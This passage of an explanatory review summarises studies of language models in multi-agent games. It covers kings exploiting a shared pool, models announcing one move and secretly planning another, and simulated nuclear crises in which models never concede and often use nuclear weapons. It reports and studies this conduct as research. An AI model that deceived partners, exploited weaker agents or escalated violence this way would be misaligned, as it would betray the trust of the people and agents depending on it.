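Borah also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Compared with the game between equals, survival rates across all eleven models fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. For the six models in the table, the falls were 53.3%, 76.7% and 86.7%. Each model played each version only five times, so a rate of 40% means two of the five games.

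The dominant players caused most of the collapses. Equal players took more than their sustainable share in 8.9% of their moves, while some bosses and kings did so in every move. The pool ran out sooner when leaders took a larger fraction of what remained. Kings who could lie took a fraction that was 13.5 percentage points larger on average.

Annotators also judged whether the players' written reasoning showed concern for the group. Subordinates usually showed more than leaders did. GPT-4o showed such concern in 90% of its explanations as an ordinary king and 50% as a king who could lie, while GPT-5 showed none as a king who could lie. These percentages are rough because there were ten explanations for each role and version.

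The subordinates had few ways to protect themselves. They couldn't talk to each other, form an alliance or fine the leader, and taking more from the pool would only have emptied it sooner.

But a king that empties the pool also harms itself. Suppose the three subordinates each take $15 a round. If the king takes $15 too, the pool recovers fully and the king gets 5 + 15 = 20 every round. If it takes the remaining $75, it gets 25 once and nothing afterwards. So taking everything leaves the king better off only in the last round. In games where the pool survived, the GPT-4o and o3 kings behaved similarly, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

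Unlike the strong party in the previous section's bargaining models, most of the other kings were not exploiting the weak for their own long-term gain. With GPT-4o-mini, the pool typically lasted one round and the four players together earned about 42, compared with 1,032 when they were equal. When Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that earned more over several rounds, they answered correctly at least 92% of the time, but many failed to act on that answer when they played as king.

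Borah based the game on a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which people played a single round. As king, GPT-4o behaved most like the human players, while smaller models took three to four times as much as people did.

### Announcements and actual moves

Players who can talk may find it easier to agree on a cooperative equilibrium if they believe each other. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports how often models do what they say they will do. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five over ten rounds, with 20 trials per condition.

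Shi and colleagues had five models play six games. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move in private. Afterwards, all five saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted each of the others. The researchers counted an announcement as broken if the actual move was different, and as a planned deception if the private plan had already named that different move.

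- In the diner's dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each player is tempted to order an expensive meal.
- In the El Farol game, going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half the group goes.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to pay a cost.
- In the tragedy of the commons, a lake collapses if the group catches too many fish.
- In the public goods game, players pay into a pool that benefits those who pay nothing too.
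- In the weakest-link game, effort is costly and the reward depends on whoever makes the least.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups where every player was the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma and 15.3% in the weakest-link game. Claude's rate ranged from zero in the weakest-link game to 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma, and Llama's from 10.2% in the tragedy of the commons to 98.6% in El Farol. Where broken announcements were most common, more than 90% of them were planned. However, the private plans are also text that the models produced, and may not reflect what led to a move.

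Agents that break their announcements sometimes cooperate more than they said they would. In the diner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which earned them an average of 2.99 points. By contrast, GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and got 2 points.

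Mixing the models led to lasting exploitation. The table shows the average payoff per round when one Llama agent announced first in a group with four agents of another model.

| The other four agents | Llama's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

When the others announced that they would order cheap meals, Llama tended to order one too, but the others ordered expensive meals regardless. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. It could have guaranteed itself at least 2 points a round by always ordering the expensive meal, so its losses came from playing badly rather than from an unequal equilibrium, and it didn't learn to play better over ten rounds.

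The gaps were much smaller in the other games. Even in the public goods game, where they were moderate, they reached only 0.45.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, neither exploited the other, but both ordered expensive meals every time and got 2 points each instead of 3. Repetition made them more honest about what they would order. At first both announced cheap meals, but by the fourth round both truthfully announced expensive ones, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a scale of 5.

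Repetition had different effects in other games. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements at first but less than a tenth by the end. In the volunteer's dilemma, the share of announcements GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to more than 30%. Shi and colleagues also cite CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark in which repetition led models to cooperate, but this cooperation weakened when their partners varied.

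### Simulated nuclear crises

The harshest results come from a simulation in which models led rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

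In 329 turns, the models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The most peaceful action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

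After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Some of the models' explanations fit the second possibility. In one game, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Fearon described similar reasoning in leaders who expect further disputes.

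In the simulation, Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had declared in roughly three quarters of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. These results show how far an opponent could rely on a model's declared intentions. They can't show whether the models would keep a treaty, because the declarations weren't agreements.

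GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a stated deadline. In the four games without one, it was usually restrained and lost every time. In the eight games with a deadline, it always used nuclear weapons and won six. This resembles the effect of a known last round. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

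The design also encouraged escalation. Each game ended with a winner, most often through a knockout that removed any chance of later retaliation. Some prompts described a leader as unpredictable or warned a rising power that its opportunity might not return. Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison, although he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Losing had no consequences for the models outside the game, which may have made them more likely to use nuclear weapons than a government whose cities could be destroyed.
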